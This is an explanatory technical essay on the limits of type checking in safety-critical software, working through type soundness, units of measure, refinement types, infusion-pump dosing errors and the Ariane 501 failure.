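# Why strongly typed languages do not prevent all safety-critical software failures

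## What type checking is, and how software faults become accidents

A type system is the set of rules a programming language uses to classify values (whole numbers, text, true-or-false answers) and reject operations that do not fit the classification. Languages with strict type systems have long been used for safety-critical software, meaning software whose misbehaviour can injure people or destroy costly equipment. The US Department of Defense commissioned Ada in the 1970s for computers inside weapons and vehicles, and its use later spread to civil aircraft, railways and rockets. Many of the same engineers are now drawn to Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015.

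Compilers for these languages, which translate programs into machine instructions, reject many mistakes before the software runs. Systems written in both languages have still failed, sometimes badly, largely because a type specifies the form of a value and often its range, but not whether the value is right for a given aircraft or patient. That depends on facts outside the program.

### Types and checks

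A variable called `altitude` might have the type "16-bit signed integer". It can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, and a program can add, subtract and compare them. Multiplying `altitude` by a person's name makes no sense, and the type checker, the part of the compiler that applies the type rules, rejects it. Programmers call this a static check because it happens before the program runs.

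Static checks cannot catch many mistakes. OpenDSA, an online textbook from Virginia Tech, gives division as an example. A compiler can usually tell from the program text that both numbers in a division are integers, but whether the divisor is zero may depend on a sensor reading that the program has not yet received. Ada and Rust check for such errors while the program runs, so the check can fail in service. An example program in the Rust Book's *Data Types* chapter holds five numbers and asks the user which to print. It compiles, but if the user enters 10, it exits with the message "index out of bounds".

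The phrase "strongly typed" has no agreed meaning. *Safety and Soundness*, a Brown University textbook chapter, calls it "at best poorly defined", and OpenDSA advises students to avoid it, while Northeastern University's *Type Safety* treats it as a synonym for "type safe". The Brown chapter instead asks whether the language has static type checks and whether the running program refuses operations on meaningless data. Java has both protections, while Python has only the run-time one. C and C++ have static types, but a C program can reinterpret one kind of data as another, and no run-time check stops it. *Strongly typed language*, a tutorial from the Ada tool maker AdaCore, adds a practical requirement that values of different types cannot be mixed unless the programmer writes out a conversion.

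A language can reasonably be called strongly typed if it keeps types apart at compile time and backs this up with run-time checks. The best-known benefit is memory safety, which guarantees that a program never reads or writes memory it is not allowed to use. For some languages, researchers have also proved type soundness, which means that a program accepted by the type checker never performs an operation the language leaves undefined.

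### One mistake in three languages

Suppose a sensor reports an altitude of 40,000 feet and a programmer tries to store it in a 16-bit signed integer, where it does not fit. In C:

```c
int reading = 40000;
int16_t altitude = reading;
```

C allows this conversion. *Conversions to signed integer types* (Ghiron, 2026) quotes the current C standard, which lets each compiler define its own result or raise a signal. GCC, a widely used compiler, subtracts 65,536 (2 to the power 16) to bring the number into range and raises no signal, according to its manual page *Integers implementation*. The program then keeps running with the aircraft's altitude stored as −25,536 feet.

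In Ada:

```ada
type Feet is range -32_768 .. 32_767;
Reading  : Integer := 40_000;
Altitude : Feet := Feet (Reading);
```

Ada would reject a bare assignment here because `Integer` and `Feet` are different types, so the programmer has written the conversion `Feet (Reading)`. The Ada Reference Manual's *Type Conversions* rules make this conversion legal whatever the value of `Reading`. The range check comes at run time, and 40,000 fails it. Tests that never went above 32,767 feet would not have caused that failure.

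In Rust:

```rust
let reading: i32 = 40_000;
let altitude: i16 = reading;
```

The compiler rejects the code with the error "mismatched types". It would do the same if the reading were 5, because it compares the types (32 bits against 16) and does not check the number.

The programmer still has to write something that compiles, and the options behave differently when the value does not fit. For a similar mismatch, the expected output in Rust's compiler tests includes a suggestion to add `.try_into().unwrap()`, which attempts the conversion and stops the program if the value does not fit, roughly as in Ada. Writing `reading as i16` also compiles, but it silently discards the bits that do not fit, as in C. An example in Rust's standard library documentation uses the same kind of cast to turn one trillion into −727,379,968. Knowing that a system was written in Rust is therefore not enough to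 tell which of the three outcomes occurred.

Features that switch off a check, or assert that it will succeed, are called escape hatches. The `unwrap` above is one. Another is Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which permits, among other things, direct use of raw memory addresses. In Ada, a programmer can suppress a check with the `Suppress` instruction. If the forbidden condition then occurs, the program is "erroneous" under the Ada Reference Manual's *Suppressing Checks* rules, and the language no longer guarantees anything about its behaviour. The `-gnatp` switch of GCC's Ada compiler has a similar effect across a program. According to GCC's *Run-Time Checks* page, the compiler then generates code on the assumption that the checked condition is true.

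Build settings can also change how a program responds to an error. When Rust arithmetic overflows, a debug build stops the program, but a release build by default wraps the number round, so 256 in an 8-bit unsigned variable becomes 0. If a team tests the debug build and ships the release build, the shipped program will handle an overflow differently from the tested one. The Rust Foundation's *Types and Traits*, a draft set of guidelines for safety-critical code, forbids relying on this implicit wrapping.

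### When a check fails

When a run-time check fails, Ada raises an exception. Normal execution stops, and control passes to a handler if the programmer wrote one. Rust panics in cases such as a bad array index or a failed `unwrap`, which usually ends the program or the part of it that was running. Both reactions are well defined. *Language guarantees*, part of the Rust guide from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that calling `unwrap` on an empty value is not undefined behaviour, because the language handles the error by panicking.

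A failed check thus stops the program when an error would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In the altitude example, the check keeps the autopilot from acting on −25,536 feet but leaves it with no altitude at all. Whether that is better depends on what the aircraft does without one. Halting a payroll program wastes an afternoon of somebody's time, but a halted infusion pump may leave a patient without the drug that keeps their blood pressure up.

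Safety engineers distinguish systems that stop when they fail from systems that fail without serious harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fail-halt system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, halts only. It defines a fail-safe system as one whose failures are all minor, meaning that the harm is comparable to the benefit of normal service. Exceptions and panics help engineers build fail-halt systems. Making such a system fail-safe also requires a backup, a harmless resting state or a human who can take over in time. Similarly, the international functional safety standard IEC 61508 classifies failures as detected or undetected, and separately as safe or dangerous, so a failure can be both detected and dangerous (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*).

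Language designers use the word "safe" for something much narrower than preventing accidents. Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* page lists deadlocks (parts of a program waiting for each other forever), integer overflow, and logic errors that neither the compiler nor a run-time check can find. The Rust project's guide to unsafe code also lists "Delete the production database" among the things Rust considers "safe". The project regards such problems as impractical to rule out altogether. A pump manufacturer therefore learns very little about the risk of overdoses from knowing that its software is written entirely in safe Rust.

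### From fault to accident

Avižienis and colleagues also define the standard terms fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause of an error, which is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. In the C example, the fault is the line that converts the reading to 16 bits. It lies dormant on every flight below 32,768 feet. At 40,000 feet it becomes active, and the error is the number −25,536 in memory. The altitude service fails if the autopilot receives that number, but no failure occurs if a fresh reading overwrites it before anything uses it.

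A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, such as an airliner climbing steeply into other traffic. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, distinguishes component failures from hazards in a column for Communications of the ACM. A component can fail harmlessly, and a hazard can arise while every component works as designed.

A second altitude computer is a good defence against random faults, but not against a software fault that both computers share. The ILO Encyclopaedia attributes random hardware failures to wear and tear, and systematic faults to errors in specification and design. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic and every copy contains them. Two computers that run the same conversion on the same reading will both produce −25,536 feet.

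Reliability also differs from safety. Reliability is continuity of correct service, while Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Leveson gives the example of a gun that fires just as reliably in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but is safe only in the desert. Her software example is the guidance code of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe on that launcher but led to the loss of an Ariane 5 when engineers reused it.

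Her strongest claim is that in hundreds of software-related accidents over about 40 years, she has found none in which programmers wrongly implemented correct, complete and safe requirements. If she is right, type checking addresses a small part of the problem. But the claim reports one expert's experience without a published count, and it depends on how she classifies the accidents. Where others blame faulty program logic, she traces the logic back to inadequate requirements. Someone who expects less detail from a requirements document would blame programming for more of the same accidents.

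### Faults that are well typed

A logical oversight is well-typed code that computes the wrong thing because its author missed a case, an order of events or a rule. Suppose a pump may give a painkiller at most every four hours, and never more than four times a day:

```ada
Due := Hours_Since_Last_Dose >= 4;
if Due then Give_Dose; end if;
```

These two lines contain no internal conflict. They compare a number with a number, and the comparison yields true or false, which is the kind of value the `if` needs. The patient can still get six doses a day, because the code omits the daily limit and a compiler cannot compare code with a rule that nobody wrote in it. The code lacks a specification, a statement of what the software must do, against which someone can judge it correct or incorrect.

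An abstraction mismatch is a difference between what a type or interface says about a value and what the value means in the physical world or in another component. AdaCore's tutorial has a compact example, in which `Meters` and `Miles` are both just alternative names for the ordinary decimal type `Float`:

```ada
Dist_Metric : constant Meters := 100.0;
Dist_Imperial := Dist_Metric;
```

`Dist_Imperial` is a variable of type `Miles`, so 100 metres has become 100 miles, and the compiler accepts it. AdaCore's remedy is to declare `Meters` and `Miles` as distinct types, after which the compiler rejects the second line. This helps and takes almost no effort, but it has limits. The programmer can still convert the value with `Miles (Dist_Metric)`, which compiles, and forget to multiply by the conversion factor. And if the 100.0 comes over a cable from another manufacturer's equipment, it arrives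 as a bare number, and the receiving program treats it as being in whatever unit its programmer assumed. Leveson considers this general kind of error, in which a controller's model of the process it controls does not match reality, the most common cause of accidents that stem from unsafe control actions.

### Four questions for any incident

An accident report rarely discusses type systems, so its bearing on them takes some working out. Four questions do most of the work.

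1. What language was the software in, if that is on record? Many famous failures involved C, assembly language (which has next to no type checking) or code whose language nobody has published. They cannot all count against typed languages. If a C program overran its memory, the case actually counts in favour of a language that would have prevented it. If the language is unknown, the case can still show what sort of fault does damage, but not that a type checker let it through.

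2. Was the faulty value well typed? The −25,536 feet in the C example was a perfectly good 16-bit integer. So were the numbers behind the six doses. An access beyond the end of an array is another matter, since both Ada and Rust check for it.

3. Which stronger type or check would have rejected the fault, and at what cost? Sometimes the answer is cheap. AdaCore's *Safe Typing* booklet describes a C program that counts good and bad items and compares the good count with the limit for bad ones; giving the two counts distinct types exposes the slip. The price is a larger number of explicit conversions, which AdaCore admits can feel painful at first. Stronger tools include the refinement type, which narrows a type by a logical condition ("an integer between 0 and 200"), and the contract, which states in code what must hold before and after a routine runs. Both require somebody to know the right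 condition. With the accident report in hand it is nearly always possible to invent a type that would have caught the fault, so the fair test is whether an engineer had reason to write it beforehand. If the check happens at run time, the cost also includes deciding what the machine should do when it fails.

4. What else could have stopped the accident? *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 paper from MIT, ranks removing the hazard, or making it much less likely, among the most effective approaches, and lists monitoring, decoupling and interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action unless set conditions hold) among the ways to do it. A mechanical limit on how much drug a pump can deliver in a day would stop the fifth dose whatever language the software was in.

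## Theory: what a proof of type soundness covers

*A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (Milner, 1978) first stated type soundness precisely, as the claim that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Milner's proof concerns a small language in which a running program can fail only if a condition is neither true nor false, or if the program tries to call something that is not a function. He represented both failures by a special value, "wrong", which has no type. He proved that a well-typed expression always yields a value of the type the checker predicted, so it can never yield "wrong". An expression that runs forever also satisfies the theorem, because the value Milner used for a computation without a result belongs to every type.

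He was modest about the result. The type checker for ML, the language he was working on, had been in use for nearly two years, and he called it a "valuable filter" that caught a significant proportion of programming errors.

### Progress and preservation

*A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (Wright and Felleisen, 1994) introduced a different method of proving soundness, which most textbooks now use. Robert Harper later arranged the proof as two theorems called progress and preservation. Both are easiest to follow for a very small language.

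This one has whole numbers, `true` and `false`, division (ignoring any remainder), the comparison `<`, and `if`. There are two types, Int and Bool, and four rules:

- A number has type Int, and `true` and `false` have type Bool.
- `a / b` has type Int if `a` and `b` both have type Int.
- `a < b` has type Bool if `a` and `b` both have type Int.
- `if c then a else b` needs a `c` of type Bool, and an `a` and `b` that share a type. The whole expression then has that type too.

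A program runs by simplifying one piece at a time:

```text
if 6 / 2 < 4 then 10 / 5 else 0
if 3 < 4 then 10 / 5 else 0
if true then 10 / 5 else 0
10 / 5
2
```

Preservation is the theorem that if an expression has type T and takes an evaluation step, the result also has type T. Progress is the theorem that a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step. An expression that is neither, such as `true / 2`, is called stuck. Together the theorems guarantee that a well-typed program never gets stuck.

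The proofs go through the language case by case. When `if true then a else b` becomes `a`, preservation holds because the typing rule required `a` to have the same type as the whole expression. Progress for `a < b` has two cases. If either side can still take a step, so can the whole expression. If both sides are finished, they must be numbers, the only finished values of type Int, and any two numbers can be compared.

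The same argument breaks down for division. In `3 / 0` both sides are values of type Int, so the expression is well typed, yet it has no next step. Harper's textbook chapter *Type Safety* describes two fixes. The language designer can make division by zero a defined error and weaken progress to say that a well-typed expression is a value, can take a step, or signals an error. Or the designer can extend the type system to accept only divisors it can prove are nonzero. The chapter notes that most languages choose the first, because a checker that demands such proofs tends to reject too many good programs.

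After the first repair, the language is sound and `3 / 0` is still a legal program. According to Brown University's textbook, every soundness theorem comes with a list of permitted errors, which developers implicitly accept when they use the type system. The list is useful because errors not on it provably cannot occur.

### Rice's theorem and the missing specification

No compiler can determine in advance exactly which programs will divide by zero. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

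No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will divide by zero. If a program P contains no division, a second program can run P and then divide 1 by 0. The second program divides by zero exactly when P finishes, so a perfect detector of division by zero would reveal whether P finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can solve for every program.

A checker that always gives a yes-or-no answer must therefore reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones. Sound type systems reject some harmless ones. In the small language above, `if true then 1 else false` would return 1, but the checker rejects it because both branches must have the same type. Milner also gave examples of useful functions that his type system rejected.

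Rice's theorem rules out a single method of checking correctness that works for every program, but particular programs can still be proved correct. Programmers can make such a proof easy to check by writing in a restricted style or adding annotations.

Undecidability explains few accidents. The main calculation in an infusion pump, a machine that delivers a drug into a vein at a steady rate, is one line of arithmetic with no loops, so a tool could analyse it exhaustively. If the programmer leaves out a factor of 60, the line is still valid arithmetic. As with the painkiller code that omitted the daily limit, the checker can't detect the error because it has no specification to compare the code with. Richer type systems let programmers write parts of a specification in a form the compiler can check.

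### One pump calculation, with better and better types

Doctors order many drugs by body weight, in units such as micrograms per kilogram per minute, as the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes. Suppose the order is for 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the patient weighs 70 kg, and the bag contains 1,600 micrograms of drug per millilitre. The pump needs a rate in millilitres per hour:

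5 × 70 × 60 / 1,600 = 13.125 mL per hour

Here are five ways to get it wrong, with the least elaborate kind of type that stops each one.

| Mistake | Rate (mL per hour) | Stopped by |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and concentration swapped | 6,857 | Distinct named types |
| Factor 60 left out | 0.219 | Units of measure |
| Weight entered as 700 kg | 131.25 | Range or refinement type |
| 6 written instead of 60 | 1.3125 | Dependent type with full specification |
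| 154 pounds entered as 154 kg | 28.875 | None of these |

If all three inputs are declared as plain decimal numbers, the compiler will reject a patient's name where the weight should be, but it won't catch any of the mistakes in the table.

Distinct named types, like the `Meters` and `Miles` in AdaCore's tutorial, stop the swap. A function that expects a weight and then a concentration will not accept them in the opposite order. The missing 60 still gets through, because Ada has no built-in rule for multiplying a dose by a weight. The simplest way to write the formula is to convert everything to plain numbers and convert the answer back:

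```ada
Rate := ML_Per_Hour (Float (Dose) * Float (Weight) / Float (Conc));
```

This code still compiles if the factor of 60 is omitted, and the result is a sixtieth of the intended dose, labelled as millilitres per hour. A careful team could define its own multiplication for each pair of types, but it would have to write a correct definition for every combination it uses.

### Units of measure

A units-of-measure type system does that work automatically. Andrew Kennedy studied such systems in his doctoral thesis, and Microsoft built one into its language F# in 2008. His announcement, Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#*, opened with the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a case for the next section. With `mcg`, `kg`, `mL`, `minute` and `hour` declared as units, the pump function looks like this:

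```fsharp
let rate (dose: float<mcg/kg/minute>) (weight: float<kg>)
         (conc: float<mcg/mL>) : float<mL/hour> =
    dose * weight * 60.0<minute/hour> / conc
```

The compiler multiplies and divides the units along with the numbers. *Units of Measure*, the F# specification, allows it to reorder units and cancel any unit against its inverse. Here the micrograms, kilograms and minutes cancel, leaving millilitres per hour. Without the 60, the result is in millilitres per minute, which does not match the declared unit, so the compiler rejects the function.

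*Avoiding Silly Mistakes with F# Unit of Measure*, a blog post by the developer Heath, works through a calculation of annual earnings in pounds that multiplies by the exchange rate when it should divide. F# accepts the line and infers that the answer is in dollars squared per pound-year. A programmer who looks at the inferred type will spot the mistake, but the compiler will reject it only if the programmer has declared which unit the answer should have.

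These types have their own soundness results. Kennedy (1997) proved in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* that a well-typed program behaves the same way whatever units its users choose, so long as they rescale the numbers to match. If the hospital switches from micrograms to milligrams, the dose becomes 0.005, the concentration becomes 1.6, and the rate is still 13.125. He had shown earlier, in his thesis, that no dimension error can occur while a well-typed program runs, which is his version of "cannot go wrong".

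Checking units does not catch a wrong pure number. In Kennedy's pendulum example, analysing the units establishes that the period is the square root of length over gravity, times some function of the angle, and that the mass is irrelevant. It cannot show that this function is close to 2π for small swings. In the pump function, `6.0<minute/hour>` has the same type as `60.0<minute/hour>`. The unit declarations do not fix the number of minutes in an hour, so the sensible defence is to define the constant once, in a library that many people use.

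Few programmers use a language with built-in dimensional checks. *A new advance on dimensional-aware scalar, vector and matrix operations in C++* (2022) observes that most high-level languages leave the meaning of numbers to the programmer's judgement. Several of them, including C++, Haskell and Java, have libraries that add these checks.

### 154 pounds

If a nurse weighs a patient of about 70 kg on a scale set to pounds and types the reading, 154, into a field marked kg, the pump runs at 28.875 mL per hour, 2.2 times the intended rate. The unit checker reports no error because the programmer wrote the input routine to label any number from the keypad `kg`. Kennedy's theorem does not cover this error because it assumes that the number is rescaled when the unit changes, and here 154 was relabeled from pounds to kg without rescaling.

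F# also erases units when it compiles, so the running program holds only the number. Some libraries keep a unit attached to each value while the program runs, but *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) points out that these libraries catch errors only after they have happened. A run-time label could help with this mistake if the scale transmitted its unit with the reading. If someone typed in the number and the program attached the label, the label would be as wrong as the F# one.

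ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, lists weights in pounds recorded as kilograms among the causes of dosing errors reported to it. AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes a 25-pound child whose weight a triage nurse entered as 25 kg. Other staff missed the error throughout the emergency visit. The child's mother, a medical student, raised the alarm, but the child had received four of the resulting larger doses before staff corrected the prescription.

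### Ranges and refinement types

The obvious next step is a refinement type that requires the weight to be plausible. In *Refinement Types*, Jhala and Vazou (2020) explain that a programmer can strengthen such conditions gradually, from ruling out division by zero, through rules such as which dates exist, to a complete description of what a routine should do.

The checker tests whether what is known about a value implies what the function requires. Suppose the pump function requires a concentration greater than 0, and another part of the program supplies one known only to be 0 or more. The checker uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for a number that is at least 0 but not greater than 0. The solver finds 0, so the checker rejects the call. This implements the second repair for `3 / 0`.

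The concentration comes from outside the program, so the checker cannot prove anything about its value beforehand. The programmer has to test whether the concentration is above 0, calculate the rate if it is, and ask again if it is not. Because of this test, the checker accepts the call that calculates the rate. The comparison still happens at run time, but the program does not compile until somebody has written it and decided what the pump should do if the comparison fails. This requirement may be the most useful thing about refinement types for safety-critical code.

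Refinement types have become less laborious to use. *Practical Range Refinement Types with Inference* (Aebi and Furia, 2026) presents Ranger, a system for whole-number ranges in which programmers usually annotate only the inputs and outputs of each function. If Ranger cannot prove that a value is in range, the programmer can write `!!` after it to postpone the check until the program runs. Solvers also impose limits. Jhala and Vazou keep to conditions that a solver can always decide, such as those in linear arithmetic. Dose times weight is a product of two unknowns, which is not linear, so guaranteeing an upper limit on the pump rate would take additional work or a run-time check.

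A weight limit of 250 kg, for example, stops an entry of 700 but not one of 154, because some patients do weigh 154 kg and the pump has to treat them too. A narrower test could require the weight to be within 20 per cent of the last one on record. This would have caught the error if the recorded weight had been right, but the 25-pound child's record contained the wrong weight.

Code can compute the wrong value even when every value is in range. An example in Aebi and Furia's paper turns a number into a point on a grid. They describe the vertical coordinate y as the lowest eight binary digits of the number, but the code computes y as the remainder after dividing the number by the height of the grid, which can give a different result. For the number 300 and a grid 100 units high, the description gives 44 and the code gives 0. The function type-checks because both values are between 0 and 99.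 Aebi and Furia write that range types cannot express full correctness.

More expressive conditions leave similar gaps. Domínguez and Spiwack (2025), in *Refinement-Types Driven Development*, used Liquid Haskell, a refinement checker for Haskell, on a routine that replaces one variable in a formula with another. The routine must rename variables when two of them would otherwise share a name. When Domínguez and Spiwack removed the renaming, Liquid Haskell reported no errors, because the routine's type stated which variables could appear in the result, and the faulty result met that condition. They also assumed some conditions, including one about the routine that picks fresh names, because that was easier than proving them. If such an assumption is false, the checker may accept a program that breaks the rule it is supposed to enforce.

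### Dependent types and a full specification

A dependent type can refer to the values in a program. Refinement types are a tame variety; the full version, found in proof assistants such as Rocq and in the language Idris, can express more or less any mathematical statement. The pump function could promise to return a number *r* together with a proof that

*r* × concentration = dose × weight × 60

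Now the compiler rejects the 6 and every other wrong formula. The programmer must supply the proof. Here the proof is a line of school algebra, but for a whole pump controller it could take far more work than writing the program.

Entering 154 still produces 28.875, and the proof still holds because 28.875 × 1,600 and 5 × 154 × 60 both equal 46,200. The function is provably correct for a patient who weighs 154 kg. If the specification had mistakenly used 6 instead of 60, the compiler would reject the correct function and accept the wrong one. An equation for the rate also does not limit the total daily dose unless someone adds that limit to the specification.

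### States, ownership and hidden data

The pump calculation is in some ways unfair to types, because it is only arithmetic. Types are often at their best in the rest of the program. Consider this definition:

```fsharp
type Pump =
    | Idle
    | Running of float<mL/hour>
    | Alarm of string
```

If the program instead kept a true-or-false field for "running" and a separate field for the rate, it could represent a pump that is running with no rate, and some routine would eventually have to handle that case. The type used here cannot represent that state. Programmers call this "making illegal states unrepresentable". If someone later adds a `Paused` state, the Rust compiler would reject any code that lists the cases but omits it, and the F# compiler would give a warning. Rust handles missing values in the same way. In Java, a variable that should refer to an object can hold `null`, which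 refers to no object. In Rust, a value that may be absent has a different type from one that is always present, and the programmer has to handle the absence or use an escape hatch such as `unwrap`.

Types can also enforce an order of events:

```rust
fn start(pump: Primed) -> Running
```

When a Rust function takes ownership of a value, the caller can no longer use it. If the start function takes ownership of a `Primed` pump, only the priming routine can create one, and the type does not allow copying, then no code can start a pump before priming it or start the same one twice. Session types extend this idea to programs that exchange messages, so the compiler can require a dose, then a confirmation, then a start command. The types cover only what the program does, so a `Primed` value shows that the priming routine ran but not that the tube is free of air.

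Domínguez and Spiwack repaired their bug this way. They hid the set of names in use inside an abstract type, whose contents other code cannot access directly. Other code could then add a name only through a single operation, which checks the name and replaces it if necessary.

A pump designer can use the same technique to guard against confusing pounds with kilograms. Suppose the dosing routine accepts only a `ConfirmedWeight`, and the one routine that can create it makes the nurse choose the unit, converts the number, and displays both values for approval. The compiler will then reject any path through the program that skips this step, including one that a new colleague adds three years later. This makes the precaution very hard to remove by accident, which is a bigger benefit than the last row of the table suggests, though it still depends on the designer anticipating the confusion and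 the nurse choosing the correct unit.

*A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual theorem, progress and preservation, "rather weak", partly because one can prove it for a language whose mechanism for hiding data is completely broken. The theorem also covers only programs that are well typed throughout, so it excludes any program with even one `unsafe` block. The paper favours a return to something nearer Milner's original method, which judges a routine by how it behaves. A routine that uses unsafe operations internally can then count as safe if someone proves that it behaves as its type requires. Researchers have completed such proofs, checked by computer, for a significant subset of Rust. *Mechanized verification of type systems using Iris* (Krebbers, 2026) also presents the method as a way to extend the guarantee to "unsafe" code. These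 proofs concern the design of a language, and a real type checker may still have bugs, which a later section discusses.

### What usually lies outside the types

A function that takes two minutes to calculate the pump rate normally has the same type as one that takes a millisecond. Researchers have built type systems that track running time, but engineers ordinarily establish timing by separate analysis and measurement. Types also don't ensure that a sensor reading is correct. If a visitor has left a bag on the bed, the bed's scale will report a weight that is well typed but too high.

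Numerical accuracy is a less obvious gap. Suppose the pump stores the total volume of drug delivered, in millilitres, as a 32-bit floating-point number and updates it every millisecond. At 13.125 mL per hour, each update adds about 0.0000036 mL. When the total reaches 64 mL, the next number the format can hold is about 0.0000076 mL higher. Each update adds less than half that difference, so the result rounds back to 64 mL, and the total stays there while the pump keeps delivering the drug. The units and formula are correct, and 64 mL is well within range. Checking the program against a specification could catch this error, but only if the specification accounted for rounding.

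A proof of type soundness also doesn't cover whether the operator entered what they meant. NursingCenter (2018) describes a nurse who set up an infusion of 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per hour but accidentally selected "Min" on the pump's menu. The pump delivered 148 mL per hour instead of 2.5 for several hours, though the patient was unharmed. The error was again a factor of 60, but no type checker could have caught this one, because micrograms per kilogram per minute is a valid unit for a dose and the software converted it correctly. The pump had a library of drugs with dose limits, which might have given a warning, but the nurse was working outside that mode without realising it.

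Limits like these are range checks on the dose, and they have the same weakness as the range check on weight. ECRI warned in material for its 2019 list of technology hazards that a pump with dosing safeguards can still deliver a dangerously wrong amount. Clinicians had told ECRI that people enter values in the wrong field relatively often when programming pumps by hand. Staff do not usually report these errors, and the pumps' analytics reports do not show them.

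## Inquiries into two spacecraft losses: Ariane 501 and Mars Climate Orbiter

People arguing about what typed languages can guarantee often cite Ariane 501, the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. Software written in Ada failed on a number that, like the altitude of 40,000 feet, was too large for a 16-bit integer. Three years later, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because two programs used different units for the same numbers. Investigators published enough detail about both losses to apply the four questions from the first section.

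### The flight

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a nine-member panel led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, investigated the accident and reported after about five weeks. According to its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket tracked its attitude (which way it was pointing) and movement with an inertial reference system, a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. This unit sent angles and velocities over a data bus to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active unit failed. The units' design, particularly the software, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

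One routine in each unit aligned the sensors before launch by finding the vertical and true north. It assumed that the rocket was standing still. The routine also calculated a number called horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity that the sensors measured.

The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It was still running because of a feature designed for Ariane 4, on which a hold in the last few seconds of the countdown could have required a new alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. To avoid this, the designers let the routine continue for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the project kept the feature so that the two rockets would have common software.

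On Flight 501 the routine was therefore due to run for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Counting from the command to ignite the main engine, about seven seconds before lift-off, events went as follows:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the horizontal bias rose much higher than the designers had expected.
2. At 36.7 seconds the standby unit tried to convert the bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The number did not fit. The unit registered an "Operand Error" and shut down.
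3. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which was running the same code on the same motion, did the same.
4. The active unit put diagnostic data about its failure on the bus. The main computer treated the data as flight data, and it had no working unit to switch to.
5. From this data the main computer calculated that the rocket had turned away from its course. It swung the booster nozzles, and then the main engine's, as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
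6. The rocket veered until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. At about 39 seconds aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

Search teams recovered both units from the swamp and savanna around the launch pad, and the contents of their memories confirmed the sequence.

Step 4 is a clear abstraction mismatch. The failing unit sent bits that described a computer fault, and the main computer read them as the rocket's attitude. The specification required a failing unit to report its failure on the bus, but the Board does not explain why the main computer failed to recognise the report. Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, argues in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that this happened because the designers had never listed the kinds of message a unit could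 send, and that if they had, they would have given error messages a separate task on the main computer.

A type like the `Pump` definition in the previous section could enforce that separation by making each message either flight data or a failure report and requiring the receiving code to handle both. But Le Lann concedes that this would not have saved the flight. With both units dead, the main computer would still have had no attitude data, even though it would have detected the loss.

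### Seven variables

Engineers had foreseen this kind of overflow. The project had capped the workload of the unit's computer at 80 per cent, and protecting a conversion uses processor time. The team therefore examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might overflow on conversion. It protected four, as the Board saw in the Ada code, and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias.

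The argument for leaving these variables unprotected was that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, which could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision, but nobody recorded the reasoning in the source code. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

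The Ada compiler had little reason to reject the conversion, which was as legal as `Feet (Reading)` in the altitude example. The overflow was detected, but possibly not by Ada's own check, because a failed range check in Ada raises `Constraint_Error`, not Operand Error. Ken Garlington, who developed flight control software at Lockheed Martin, wrote an Ada example of such a conversion. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he writes that the result with checks switched off depends on the hardware, and that 16-bit machines will usually generate an interrupt.

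The response to the exception destroyed the rocket. The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, and a unit could not restart in flight because recalculating the attitude was too difficult. The Board traced this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. This fault was systematic, and the rule switched off two healthy units. A backup also stopped in the UK air traffic control failure of 2023, which the next section covers.

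The units were not even good fail-halt systems, since the active one left misleading data on the bus as it went.

On the Board's account, the rocket would probably have survived if the software had been in C and the number had silently wrapped round, because the alignment results had no use after lift-off. Le Lann, however, describes the horizontal bias as a value that went to the main computer and helped determine the nozzle commands, in which case a wrapped number could have been dangerous too. The Board's description deserves more weight because the Board had examined the code and Le Lann was working from its report.

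If the Board is right, the overflow would have produced only a harmless wrong number, and the software's correct response to it caused the loss of the rocket. Designers should therefore decide, for each check, what happens after a failure. Checks are still worth having, because an unchecked overflow in the attitude calculation itself would have steered the rocket with a wrong number. The Board recommended confining exceptions to the task in which they occur, where feasible, and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best estimate.

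### Why the Board blamed specification and design

The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" in the inertial unit's software, although the supplier had built what its customer asked for. The specification required the shutdown. It also contained no Ariane 5 trajectory data, because the partners had agreed to leave that data out. The supplier was therefore not required to show that the unit would work on an Ariane 5 flight, and nobody tested whether it would.

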